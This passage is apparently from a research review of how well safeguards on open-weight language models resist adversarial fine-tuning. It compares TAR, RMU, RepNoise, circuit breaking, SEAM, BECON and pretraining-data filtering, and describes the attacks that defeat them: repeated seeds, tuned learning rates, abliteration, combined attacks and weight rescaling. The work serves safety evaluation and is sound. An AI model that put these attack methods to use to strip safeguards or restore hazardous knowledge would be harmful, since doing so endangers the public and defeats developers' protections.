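∇_θ L(θ′) = (I + ∂Δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇L(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix. TAR drops the ∂Δ/∂θ term, in effect pretending that the attack would move the weights by the same amount wherever it started. That leaves only the gradient at the attacked weights, which the program applies directly to the original ones.

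The full objective has two terms:

minimise over θ: λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

E is an average over the simulated attacks. The tamper-resistance loss L_TR is low when the attacked model still lacks the hazardous knowledge. The retain loss L_retain is low when the model, before any attack, predicts ordinary text well and has activations close to those it had before the loop began. The two λs set how much weight each loss gets. Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 lowered the average biology score after attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, from 62.5% to 54.7%.

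The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a lot. The attacker tries to reduce the cross-entropy, which for each token is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct one. The obvious defence is to negate this, so that the outer loop makes the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss shot up at the start of the simulated attack and then quickly came down again. The defence had raised the starting point of the curve and left the rest much as it was. So they maximised the entropy of the attacked model's predictions instead:

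H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token in the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over every token. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no headway at any of the 64 steps.

They justify using entropy mainly by the fact that it worked, but a problem that Henderson and colleagues ran into suggests why it did. If a defender trains a model to be wrong about a yes-or-no question, the model may end up wrong every time, and an attacker can then get the right answers by flipping the model's answers. A model that is evenly unsure gives the attacker less information about the right answer.

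### TAR's own tests

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked their biology model in 26 ways and their chemistry and cybersecurity models in 24, normally for 500 steps. The table compares TAR with RMU, Li and colleagues' successor to the CUT unlearning method. Its post-attack scores are averages over all the attacks.

| WMDP subject | No defence | RMU, before → after attack | TAR, before → after attack | MMLU, no defence → TAR |
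|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

This is a large improvement on RMU, although the model lost a substantial amount of general knowledge. But the worst case matters more than the average. The 35.2% average for biology could result from every attack achieving a little, or from five attacks restoring the score to 65% and the other 21 achieving nothing.

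The second case seems closer to the truth. TAR held against most of the attacks but was less reliable against low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) and some learning rates outside the range it had trained on. Its training simulated only full fine-tuning attacks. This gap matters because an attacker with modest hardware would probably try LoRA first.

Tamirisa and colleagues argue that such gaps are fixable. An earlier version of TAR had failed against a two-stage attack that mixed harmless and hazardous training, with the biology score reaching 58.7%. After they added a short version of that attack to the simulations, the score after the full attack fell to 29.7%. This is good evidence that TAR can learn to resist a particular attack, but it also means the defender has to think of that attack before release.

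TAR did much less for refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded with TAR, compared with 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. Before the attacks, TAR was worse, with 31.4% succeeding compared with 14.7%. With TAR, the score on a test of conversational ability also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

TAR's headline claim shrank from thousands of steps to hundreds partly because of a software fault. A widely used library was overriding the random seeds that set the order of the training data, so the attacks in the original tests used data orders that had already appeared in TAR's simulations. Qi and colleagues found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps varied when they shuffled the data differently. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this, corrected the fault, and ran the same 1,000-step attack five times, changing only the order of the data. The defence held for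 about 500 steps in all five runs, after which the results varied.

### Short simulated attacks and long real ones

TAR survived 500 steps of fine-tuning in most of its developers' tests, although it was trained against only 64-step attacks. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and stayed far above the level at which the knowledge returns. The same attack undid LLMU, an older unlearning method, in under 20 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues also trained TAR against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and found that longer simulations made the model resist attacks for longer.

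TAR's objective doesn't cover what happens after step 64. If the attacker's loss stays flat beyond that point, it may be because fine-tuning from those weights leads nowhere useful, and the defence might then last for a very long time. Or the flat stretch may end some distance past the steps TAR trained on, as the erratic results after 500 steps suggest. The first-order approximation probably also gets worse for longer attacks, because the further an attack moves the weights, the less informative the final gradient is about the starting weights.

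The defender could simulate longer attacks, but this takes much more computation than lengthening a real attack. With 750 outer updates, every extra step in the simulated attack adds 750 steps to the defender's training. Simulating attacks of 10,000 steps would take 7.5 million steps, and an attacker could respond by training for 20,000. The defender can count on some generalisation to longer attacks, so it may not need to simulate their full length.

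Casper and colleagues note that TAR and similar methods each train against only a narrow class of attacks. They suggest that these methods might improve if they trained against more varied attacks, ran for much longer, or were applied during pretraining. They also acknowledge that there may be some knowledge that no method applied after pretraining can deeply remove.

### Representation noising and circuit breaking

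Two other defences appear in most comparisons, and both work on the model's activations without simulating an attack. One of them, representation noising (RepNoise), turns the activations on harmful text into noise, in the hope that an attacker will have to rebuild the information they held rather than just uncover it.

Circuit breaking trains the model so that its activations on harmful requests are at right angles to the ones it would originally have had:

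cos(h_new, h_old) ≈ 0

where h_old and h_new are the activations before and after the safeguard. Circuit breaking mainly aims to stop jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying, and it is very good at this. In the refusal tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, only 1.4% of jailbreaks worked on the circuit-breaking model before fine-tuning, the lowest share for any method they tried. After fine-tuning, 84.8% worked, which was the highest. RepNoise went from 18.8% to 74.5%, although on an older model, Llama-2-7B. Resistance to clever prompts is evidently a poor guide to resistance to training.

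### A comparison on one model

In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to test ten existing defences against the same relearning attack. Nine of the ten are applied after pretraining. They counted the training steps until a model passed 60% on WMDP's biology questions, at each of five learning rates. The table gives the average number of steps over three runs for six of the nine defences, at four of the learning rates. NPO trains the model against producing hazardous text, and GradDiff raises the loss on hazardous text while keeping it low on ordinary text. "Over 510" means that the model had not reached 60% when the attack ended.

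| Defence | Starting score | Lowest learning rate | 5 times the lowest | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | over 510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | over 510 | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

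At the higher learning rates, which any competent attacker would try, most of the defences lasted a few dozen steps. At the lowest rate, most of them look strong, and TAR's final score was only 30.7% after 510 steps. But this rate is so low that even the undefended model took 93 steps to get from 48.2% to 60%. (O'Brien and colleagues measured 72.4% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, so the two groups probably scored the questions differently.) A tester who tried only the lowest rate would conclude that the defences work.

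TAR and GradDiff are among the best of these methods, though GradDiff's figure of 223 is an average of three runs with very different results. At the highest learning rate, TAR delayed the attacker by 56 steps compared with no defence. The 10,000-step attack on the Deep Ignorance models cost about half a cent per step. If the steps against TAR cost the same, TAR would have added about 28 cents to the cost of the attack.

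These numbers warrant some caution, partly because Rosati and colleagues published them in a paper presenting their own defence, SpecDef, and researchers have an incentive to make the alternatives to their own method look weak. However, Domenic Rosati was also lead author on one of those alternatives, RepNoise, which did no better than the others. The step counts are also coarse, apparently because the researchers checked the model only every ten steps.

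It is also unclear why TAR failed after 66 steps here when it mostly survived 500 in its developers' tests. An unfamiliar learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because TAR's simulated attacks used one learning rate above and one below the highest in this comparison. The two groups used different versions of Llama 3 and may have used different attack data. If small changes like these can shorten a defence's lifetime by a factor of seven, a developer can't safely rely on the longer figure.

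### Several hundred steps, or a few dozen?

Casper and colleagues give a higher estimate, based on a survey of the wider literature. They estimate that the best safeguards withstand several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, counting only tests by people other than the method's developers. They add that ordinary safety training and unlearning usually fail within dozens of steps, and that methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

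The survey's range is compatible with the 2026 comparison, in which the same TAR model lasted for 66, 126 or more than 510 steps, depending on the learning rate. A survey that covers attacks of varying quality should find a similar range. "Several hundred" steps fairly describes what the best methods have survived in outside tests, but it probably overestimates how many steps a well-chosen attack needs.

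Some of the remaining disagreement with developers comes from the use of different units. Developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. At TAR's usual batch size of 64, 10,000 examples are about 156 steps, so a model can resist 10,000 examples and still fail after 200 steps.

The practical conclusion is much the same whichever estimate is right. At half a cent per step, 500 steps cost $2.50, and trying 40 settings for 500 steps each would cost only $100.

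### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Since TAR, some researchers have tried to make a successful attack worthless instead of slow. SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning wrecks its general abilities. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_b the gradient on harmless data. SEAM adds a term to the training loss that measures how far the two point the same way:

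L_sd = cos(g_a, g_b)

Minimising L_sd pushes the gradients towards opposite directions, so each step an attacker takes to make the model better at harmful tasks makes it worse at everything else. A second term raises the loss on harmful data, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. A third term trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests.

Wang and colleagues report that mild attacks on SEAM models produce very little harmful behaviour, while intense ones cause the model to collapse. They describe this as a no-win situation for the attacker, which seems too strong because the attacker still has the original file. An attacker whose model collapses loses only the compute used in the failed run, and can try again with gentler settings or mix in ordinary text to protect the model's general abilities. SEAM makes the gradients oppose each other at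 the released weights, but they may not stay opposed as the weights change. The paper's attacks and defence also used different examples from the same dataset of harmful questions, which makes the defender's task easier.

Other groups have pursued the same idea. CTRAP trains a model to start repeating a fixed token under harmful fine-tuning, and SDD makes high-quality answers less likely after such fine-tuning. Token Buncher (2026) defends against harmful reinforcement learning, which most of this literature ignores.

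BECON, a defence published in November 2026 by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, returns to slowing the attacker down. One small step of length ρ in the attacker's best direction reduces the harmful loss L_H by approximately

ρ · ‖∇L_H(θ)‖

so BECON trains the model to make this gradient small. The released weights then sit on a plateau, where the attacker's first steps achieve very little. It also distorts the curvature of the loss, to make progress slower once the attacker gets moving.

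They tested BECON, TAR and RepNoise on Llama-2-7B with LoRA attacks that trained for up to 100 epochs on only harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of replies to malicious prompts that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

| Defence | 5 epochs | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
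| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

Which defence works best depends on how long the attack lasts. BECON looks close to a solution after five or ten epochs, but RepNoise is ahead after 20, and all three defences perform almost the same after 100. TAR is the weakest here for most of the attack, which is consistent with its modest results on refusals, although it did comparatively well at protecting biology knowledge.

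The learning rate mattered just as much. In a separate set of attacks, doubling it raised RepNoise's score from 9.6% to 54.5%, and increasing it fivefold raised BECON's from 1.0% to 34.3%. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. BECON affects the model's general knowledge less than TAR does. Its MMLU score was 45.1%, compared with 45.7% for the undefended model, although it lost about four points on two other benchmarks.

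Their tests on hazardous knowledge were much shorter. They combined BECON with NPO on Zephyr-7B and retrained the model on text about the biology it had unlearned. After three epochs, the combined model answered 26% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 51% for NPO alone. When they varied the number of training examples, the largest attack they report used 60, after which the combined model scored 36% and NPO alone scored 63%. Sixty examples is less than one batch in TAR's standard tests, so these results are little evidence of how well BECON would protect knowledge from an attacker who trained for longer.

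## Is one long run a harder test than many short ones?

An attacker with a budget of 10,000 fine-tuning steps can use them all in one run or split them into ten runs of 1,000 steps, each with different settings or a different ordering of the data. Only one of the ten has to work. The evidence so far suggests that repeated attempts are more effective against refusal training and unlearning, but a single long run is probably the harder test when the model never learned the restricted material.

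### Why the best attempt counts

Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a probability p = 0.2 of breaking the safeguard, a tester who runs the attack once has an 80% chance of seeing the safeguard hold. An attacker who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of breaking the safeguard at least once, and 20 runs raise that to 99%. Even if p is only 0.05, 40 runs give an 87% chance of success.

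By the same formula, if p were 0.45, five attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. Five failures therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, an attack that works almost half the time. Forty failures with no successes would lower the upper limit on p to about 7%.

Real attempts are never fully independent. Data on abliteration, which deletes a refusal direction without fine-tuning, give a rough idea of how much this matters. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N randomly chosen configurations produced a harmful answer. For two defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the table compares this share with what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single configuration.

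| Configurations tried | SEAM, measured | SEAM, predicted | TAR, measured | TAR, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | – | 13% | – |
| 5 | 16% | 18% | 35% | 50% |
| 10 | 28% | 34% | 44% | 75% |
| 20 | 49% | 56% | 52% | 94% |
| 96 (all) | 96% | 98% | 68% | over 99% |

The formula works well for SEAM but badly for TAR, probably because some requests get past TAR easily and others hardly ever do, so extra attempts mostly succeed on the same easy requests.

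Attackers can also do better than random attempts by learning from earlier ones. The researchers used a separate set of requests to choose the best configuration in advance, and it succeeded on 84% of requests against SEAM, compared with 4% for a configuration picked at random.

An attacker with a fixed budget has to trade the number of attempts against their length. Let p(T) be the chance that a run of T steps succeeds. A budget of B steps pays for B/T runs, so the overall chance is

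1 − (1 − p(T))^(B/T)

For a fixed total number of steps split into independent runs of equal length, the chance that at least one run succeeds is highest at the run length T that maximises −ln(1 − p(T)) / T, where p(T) is the chance that a single run of T steps succeeds. As a hypothetical example, if p is zero at 400 steps, 0.3 at 1,000 and 0.9 at 10,000, an attacker with 10,000 steps in total has no chance of success with 25 runs of 400 steps, a 90% chance with one long run, and a 97% chance with ten runs of 1,000 steps.

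TAR may behave a bit like this, since its results began to vary only after about 500 steps in its developers' repeated runs. An attacker would want several runs, each longer than that.

### Five shuffles of the same data

The 2024 re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues showed that repeated attempts matter. They tested the developers' released RepNoise and TAR models, mostly using the kinds of attack that the developers claimed these models could resist.

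The original RepNoise code fed the training examples to the model in a fixed order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling and ran each attack five times, keeping the model, settings, data and scoring the same. The published scores fell within the range of the new results, so the RepNoise paper had reported its one run accurately. But at two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack.

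They then repeated three of TAR's own attacks, each lasting 1,000 steps. The TAR paper had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the score on WMDP's biology questions only to about 45%. They ran each attack with five random seeds, and the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning. The published figures were again within the range of the new results, but one run per attack had not been enough to show how far each attack could raise the score.

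Other small changes mattered. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used public library, the attacks became more reliable, and RepNoise protected the model no better than having no defence. A different learning-rate schedule made one erratic attack on TAR work consistently without requiring more steps.

They also found a plausible explanation. In the first few steps of an attack on TAR, the gradients became enormous, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. If so, TAR's resistance depended partly on the attacker's training going wrong. A longer run doesn't fix that problem, but an attacker who tries a few different settings may well find a stable one.

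Changing the question format revealed hidden knowledge only in the first released version of TAR. The developers traced this to biology text accidentally included in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities, and they removed that text. But the corrected model often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

Both versions scored under 5% on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. The corrected model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also complied with more harmful requests outside biology, 32.2% on the SORRY-Bench benchmark compared with 22.2%.

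Qi and colleagues also object to how the paper averaged its results. Of the 28 attacks in the version they examined, 20 were variations of one approach on one dataset and only two used LoRA, so the average gave little weight to the method that worked best against TAR.

Besides asking developers to limit their claims, they advise attacking a safeguard with well-tested software and with methods designed for that defence. Developers should repeat each attack with several seeds and report the worst result. Before claiming that a model has unlearned something, they should also change the question format and fine-tune the model on unrelated data to see whether the knowledge comes back.

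Qi and colleagues think a safeguard that survives only harmless fine-tuning by ordinary users would still be progress, as long as its developer claims no more than that.

### Forty trials per attack

Two defences are a small sample. TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, applied repeated attempts on a much larger scale. Eight of its nine attacks were forms of fine-tuning. The software ran 40 trials of each of these eight on each of 21 models, about 6,700 runs in total, and used the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. The ninth attack changes the numerical form of the prompt, not the model's weights. Each run of it used seven to eight times as much computing, so the researchers tested only one fixed configuration.

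The worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 for every model, and undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a variant of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with harmful requests written in a particular style. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain full fine-tuning and 0.81 for plain LoRA, so the choice among these attacks made little difference after 40 trials.

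The study also shows that a weak test can make a defence look stronger than it is. Booster trains a model so that a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning has little effect. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings against a weakened attack, which ran for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. On Qwen3-8B, the tuning lowered the attack's score from 0.56 to 0.07. They then ran the full-strength LoRA attack on the three models they had defended with Booster and with a version of TAR. Every score was at least 0.82, with or without the extra tuning.

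Taking the best of 40 trials can also overstate how well the attack works, because the top score may be partly due to luck in the measurement. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) give an idea of the size of this effect in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Scores also varied when they tested a single model several times.

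Testers can deal with this by scoring the winning model again on new requests. For the same reason, readers shouldn't make much of differences of a few hundredths between defences in TamperBench, though the overall result doesn't depend on them.

An average over attacks is still useful as a rough guide to how much searching an attacker would have to do. According to a second automated grader, the released TAR model averaged 0.41 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. So TAR probably made a successful attack harder to find. This would matter much less to an attacker who can make 40 attempts than to one who can make only three.

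### Why the attack has to leave a useful model

A search that rewards only harmful compliance can find models that agree to everything but can do very little. After such a search, Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, not far above the score of about 10% expected from guessing on a ten-option test. A model like that would be little help with a difficult and dangerous project, so Hossain and colleagues capped the loss of ability at a tenth.

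Relaxing the limit from a tenth to a fifth raised the harmfulness scores further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. The right limit depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants abusive messages could put up with a fairly damaged model, but one who needs expert advice could not. So it would make sense to report results at several limits, as this study did.

MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for general ability here. When an attack lowered the MMLU-Pro score by a tenth or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least a tenth in 79% to 89% of cases. But the researchers used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions. At a score of 45%, the standard error is about two percentage points and the permitted loss is 4.5 points, so some models near the limit could have been misclassified.

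A more serious problem is that the limit ignores damage done by the defence itself, because it compares the attacked model with the same model just before the attack. The released TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. An attacked version would pass with just over 16%. TAR's worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but the attacked model may not have been much use to the attacker, and the defended model wouldn't be much use to ordinary users either. Comparing the attacked model with the undefended original as well would reveal this damage.

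### Safeguards that yield only to length

Length still matters if a model lacks some knowledge, because training has to supply it. Ten short runs don't add up to a long one, since each starts again from the released weights. Shuffling the data shouldn't help much, because the model has roughly the same amount to learn in every run. p(T) would stay near zero up to some length and then rise quickly towards one, so the attacker's best plan would be a single run slightly longer than that.

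This is a good argument, but only for knowledge that is missing from the model. Qi and colleagues suggest a way to check. If a model has lost something, training on data that doesn't contain it shouldn't bring it back. They fine-tuned the TAR model on text that its unlearning was not supposed to affect, and its score on the restricted biology questions largely recovered. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the harmful behaviour. Neither attack taught the model anything new, and the same is probably true of the attacks Che and colleagues used to undo unlearning methods within 16 steps.

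Zloczower and colleagues tested the effect of run length directly. They had reviewed 15 defences and found that each protects a model only against a limited attacker, such as one who moves the weights a short distance or trains for a few steps. They predicted that all 15 would weaken as training continued, so they applied six of them to four models and attacked each combination at three learning rates for 3,375 steps.

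In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on StrongREJECT's scale. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528. Some models also became more capable. For Llama-2 with a defence called Vaccine, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate, while the average score on four ability tests rose from 45% to 54%.

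These results support the prediction, but they don't show that very long runs were necessary. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first 1,125 steps, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. Training for longer can also reduce harmfulness. Qwen3-8B with a defence called VAA reached a harmfulness of 0.363 and then dropped to 0.241, by which time its average ability score had fallen from 46% to 26%. An attacker could save copies of the model during the run and go back to an earlier one, so testers should do the same.

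VAA on another model, Zephyr-7B, was the one real exception. The defended model's harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any of the three learning rates, although it was much less capable than the undefended Zephyr from the start. Each of these attacks used a single random seed and the same dataset. The result could mean that VAA suits this model unusually well, or that none of the three attacks was well suited to breaking VAA. Forty varied attacks would probably do more to settle which explanation is right than running the same attack for another 10,000 steps.

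A sensible test for refusal training is a wide search over seeds, settings and types of data, with runs of up to about 1,000 steps and a limit on how much ability the model can lose. Unlearning needs the same search, plus the checks with unrelated data and different question formats. Defences trained against simulated attacks, such as TAR, need runs much longer than those simulated attacks, repeated several times.

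A very long run with plenty of relevant data is mainly worth doing on filtered models. A few shorter runs can help choose the settings first, but the tester should keep more than one candidate, because a learning rate that makes the fastest progress over 500 steps might ruin the model over 10,000.

### Longer searches and combined attacks

Neither Qi and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues tested very long runs. Qi and colleagues attacked TAR for 1,000 steps, and the longest setting in Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench was 1,024. Zloczower and colleagues trained for about three times as long but did not run a comparable search. None of the three studies included a model with filtered pretraining data, so they don't directly show whether such a model would resist 40 varied attempts as well as it resists one.

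The two studies also ran their attacks one at a time. A real attacker could fine-tune a model and then use abliteration, or do the reverse. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports one combination, abliteration with a trick that starts the model's reply for it. Against a three-billion-weight Llama model defended with SEAM, the two methods succeeded on 41% and 20% of requests separately and on 80% together. Against the same model defended with TAR, they succeeded on 22% and 3% separately and on 13% together. Combining attacks can make them much stronger but doesn't always, so a tester has to try combinations as well as individual attacks.

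## Does filtering the pretraining data hold up longer?

Models with filtered pretraining data have withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while most safeguards added after pretraining fail within dozens or hundreds. Whether the missing knowledge explains this advantage is now in dispute. In October 2026, researchers sped up an attack on one of the best-known filtered models just by rewriting its weights in an equivalent form.

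### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

The case for filtering rests on the hypothesis that fine-tuning quickly uncovers hidden knowledge but needs far more data and steps to teach a model what it never learned. The 2023 experiment with plot twists gave some evidence for this, but only in tiny models.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran a cleaner test. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean about as well as any model could. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs.

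Next they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates. The model that used to know Korean relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. The model that had started from random weights was about as slow as the English-only one. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the restricted skills.

The three models gave nearly the same answers, but only the one previously trained on Korean relearned it quickly. This is good evidence for the hypothesis. It also means that no test of a model's outputs, however thorough, can show how long a safeguard will last. However, the models were small and the attacks were short.

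### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien and colleagues tried filtering on models large enough to answer questions about biology. They started with a collection of scientific papers on restricted subjects, released with WMDP. A language model extracted technical terms from these papers and checked that each was relevant. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left a list of 6,178 terms.

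The filter has two stages. First, a simple text search counts the listed terms in each document and passes any document with fewer than two. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass this stage, which takes almost no computation. The filter then runs a small text classifier on the rest to determine which to remove. Running both stages on all the training data adds only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

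The list tends to remove too much. In a test that included ordinary web pages, it flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

The models have 6.9 billion weights. They trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and instructions in a final phase called annealing. The "strong" filter removes every flagged document without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of documents from the first phase and 9.4% from the second. The "weak" filter is the same in the first phase, but in the second it keeps flagged documents that the classifier classifies as harmless, and removes only 5.0%. An unfiltered model was the baseline. The filtered models trained twice on a little of their remaining text, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

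| Test, before any attack | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, without easily guessed questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The test in the third row never gives the model all four options together, so the model can't compare them for clues. The filtered models score about 25% on this test, the same as random guessing. Their higher scores in the first two rows may come from leftover knowledge or from skill at multiple-choice tests. Filtering barely reduced the models' general ability.

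The baseline is weak, though, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full set of questions. An attacker who restores a filtered model to the baseline's level on the second row gains only eight or nine points.

### Ten thousand steps

The main attack was the 305-million-token run that costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times on each model, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, either alone or with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand interference with its activations. They left out TAR because it is expensive and delicate to train and had done badly in outside tests.

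The filtered models resisted tampering best in every test but one, an attack on the activations that worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions. The same attack failed when the model had to judge each answer separately, so it may have taught the model to exploit the multiple-choice format.

O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as more than ten times as resistant as the best methods applied after pretraining. That fits the fine-tuning step counts, which are 10,000 for filtering and at most several hundred for the earlier methods.

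But a model can resist an attack for 10,000 steps while its score still rises, and Maiwald and colleagues count the same attack as roughly enough to undo the filtering. The gap on the harder-to-guess questions is only eight or nine points, so a modest rise could take a model from "resistant" to "mostly recovered". The safest reading is that filtering delayed recovery for thousands of steps, and that little of the gap may have remained at the end.

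The published curves also show the average of the four attacks, with a band for the spread, whereas an attacker would keep the best of the four. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their attacks and tried mixing in harmless text, which didn't help, but they think other attacks would probably work better. In the previous section's terms, they tested a long run but didn't search much for stronger attacks.

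### Where filtering doesn't help

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues, with another model's help, wrote 1,000 questions, each answerable from the abstract of a particular biology paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well. This matters because many AI systems can now search the web for information missing from their training data.

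Circuit breaking withstood much less fine-tuning than filtering, but it worked better against attackers who supplied the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even then. Models with both safeguards were the hardest to attack overall, but no model, even with both, resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, people who can find a document with a search tool can also read it themselves, so the model may not add much. This is more reassuring when the attacker needs a single fact than when they are working on a long project, where the model might help by reading hundreds of papers and working out how they fit together.

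Filtering also seems to do little to prevent behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models built by another group, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both for about 1,200 steps to comply with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning, and examples in the prompt made it misbehave more easily than the other model.

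The results for scientific knowledge are mixed too. Casper and colleagues note that filtering has worked less well on niche scientific topics, and that one filter was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They add that developers rarely publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to explain why only some filters work.

### The same model in different weights

The argument from Deep Ignorance runs from slow relearning to missing knowledge. The weak point is that how fast a model learns depends on more than what it knows. Take a toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, that computes

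y = a · b · x

Setting both weights to 1 gives the same output for every x as setting *a* to 4 and *b* to ¼. But the two versions learn at different speeds. If L is the loss and η the learning rate, one small gradient step changes the output by about

−η · (a² + b²) · x² · dL/dy

The sum a² + b² is 2 in the balanced version and just over 16 in the lopsided one, so the lopsided version moves about eight times as far in one step. Going back to the balanced version slows learning down again.

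Language models contain many pairs like this. Each attention head, a part of the network that relates words to one another, multiplies two sets of weights together. Anyone can scale one set up and the other down by the same factor without changing the model's outputs. This rescaling takes one pass over the weights and requires no data or training.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, did this to two of the Deep Ignorance models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. They then fine-tuned all the weights on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates, holding out 100 questions for testing. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the last column, which gives the median.

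| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on unseen questions | Updates to first reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn fast | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The rewritten filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions, and the rewritten unfiltered model learned more slowly than the ordinary filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once one allows for such rewriting.

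It is a clever experiment, but that conclusion goes too far. Accuracy on the training questions partly measures memorisation. On unseen questions, rewriting closed about 60% of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, leaving a gap of six points. With only 100 test questions, each score has a sampling error of around five points, so the true gap could be noticeably larger or smaller.

Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one, but they didn't report a sped-up unfiltered model. If the same method would also speed up the unfiltered model, it might regain its lead. Measuring how much filtering adds would require comparing the fastest attack on each model.

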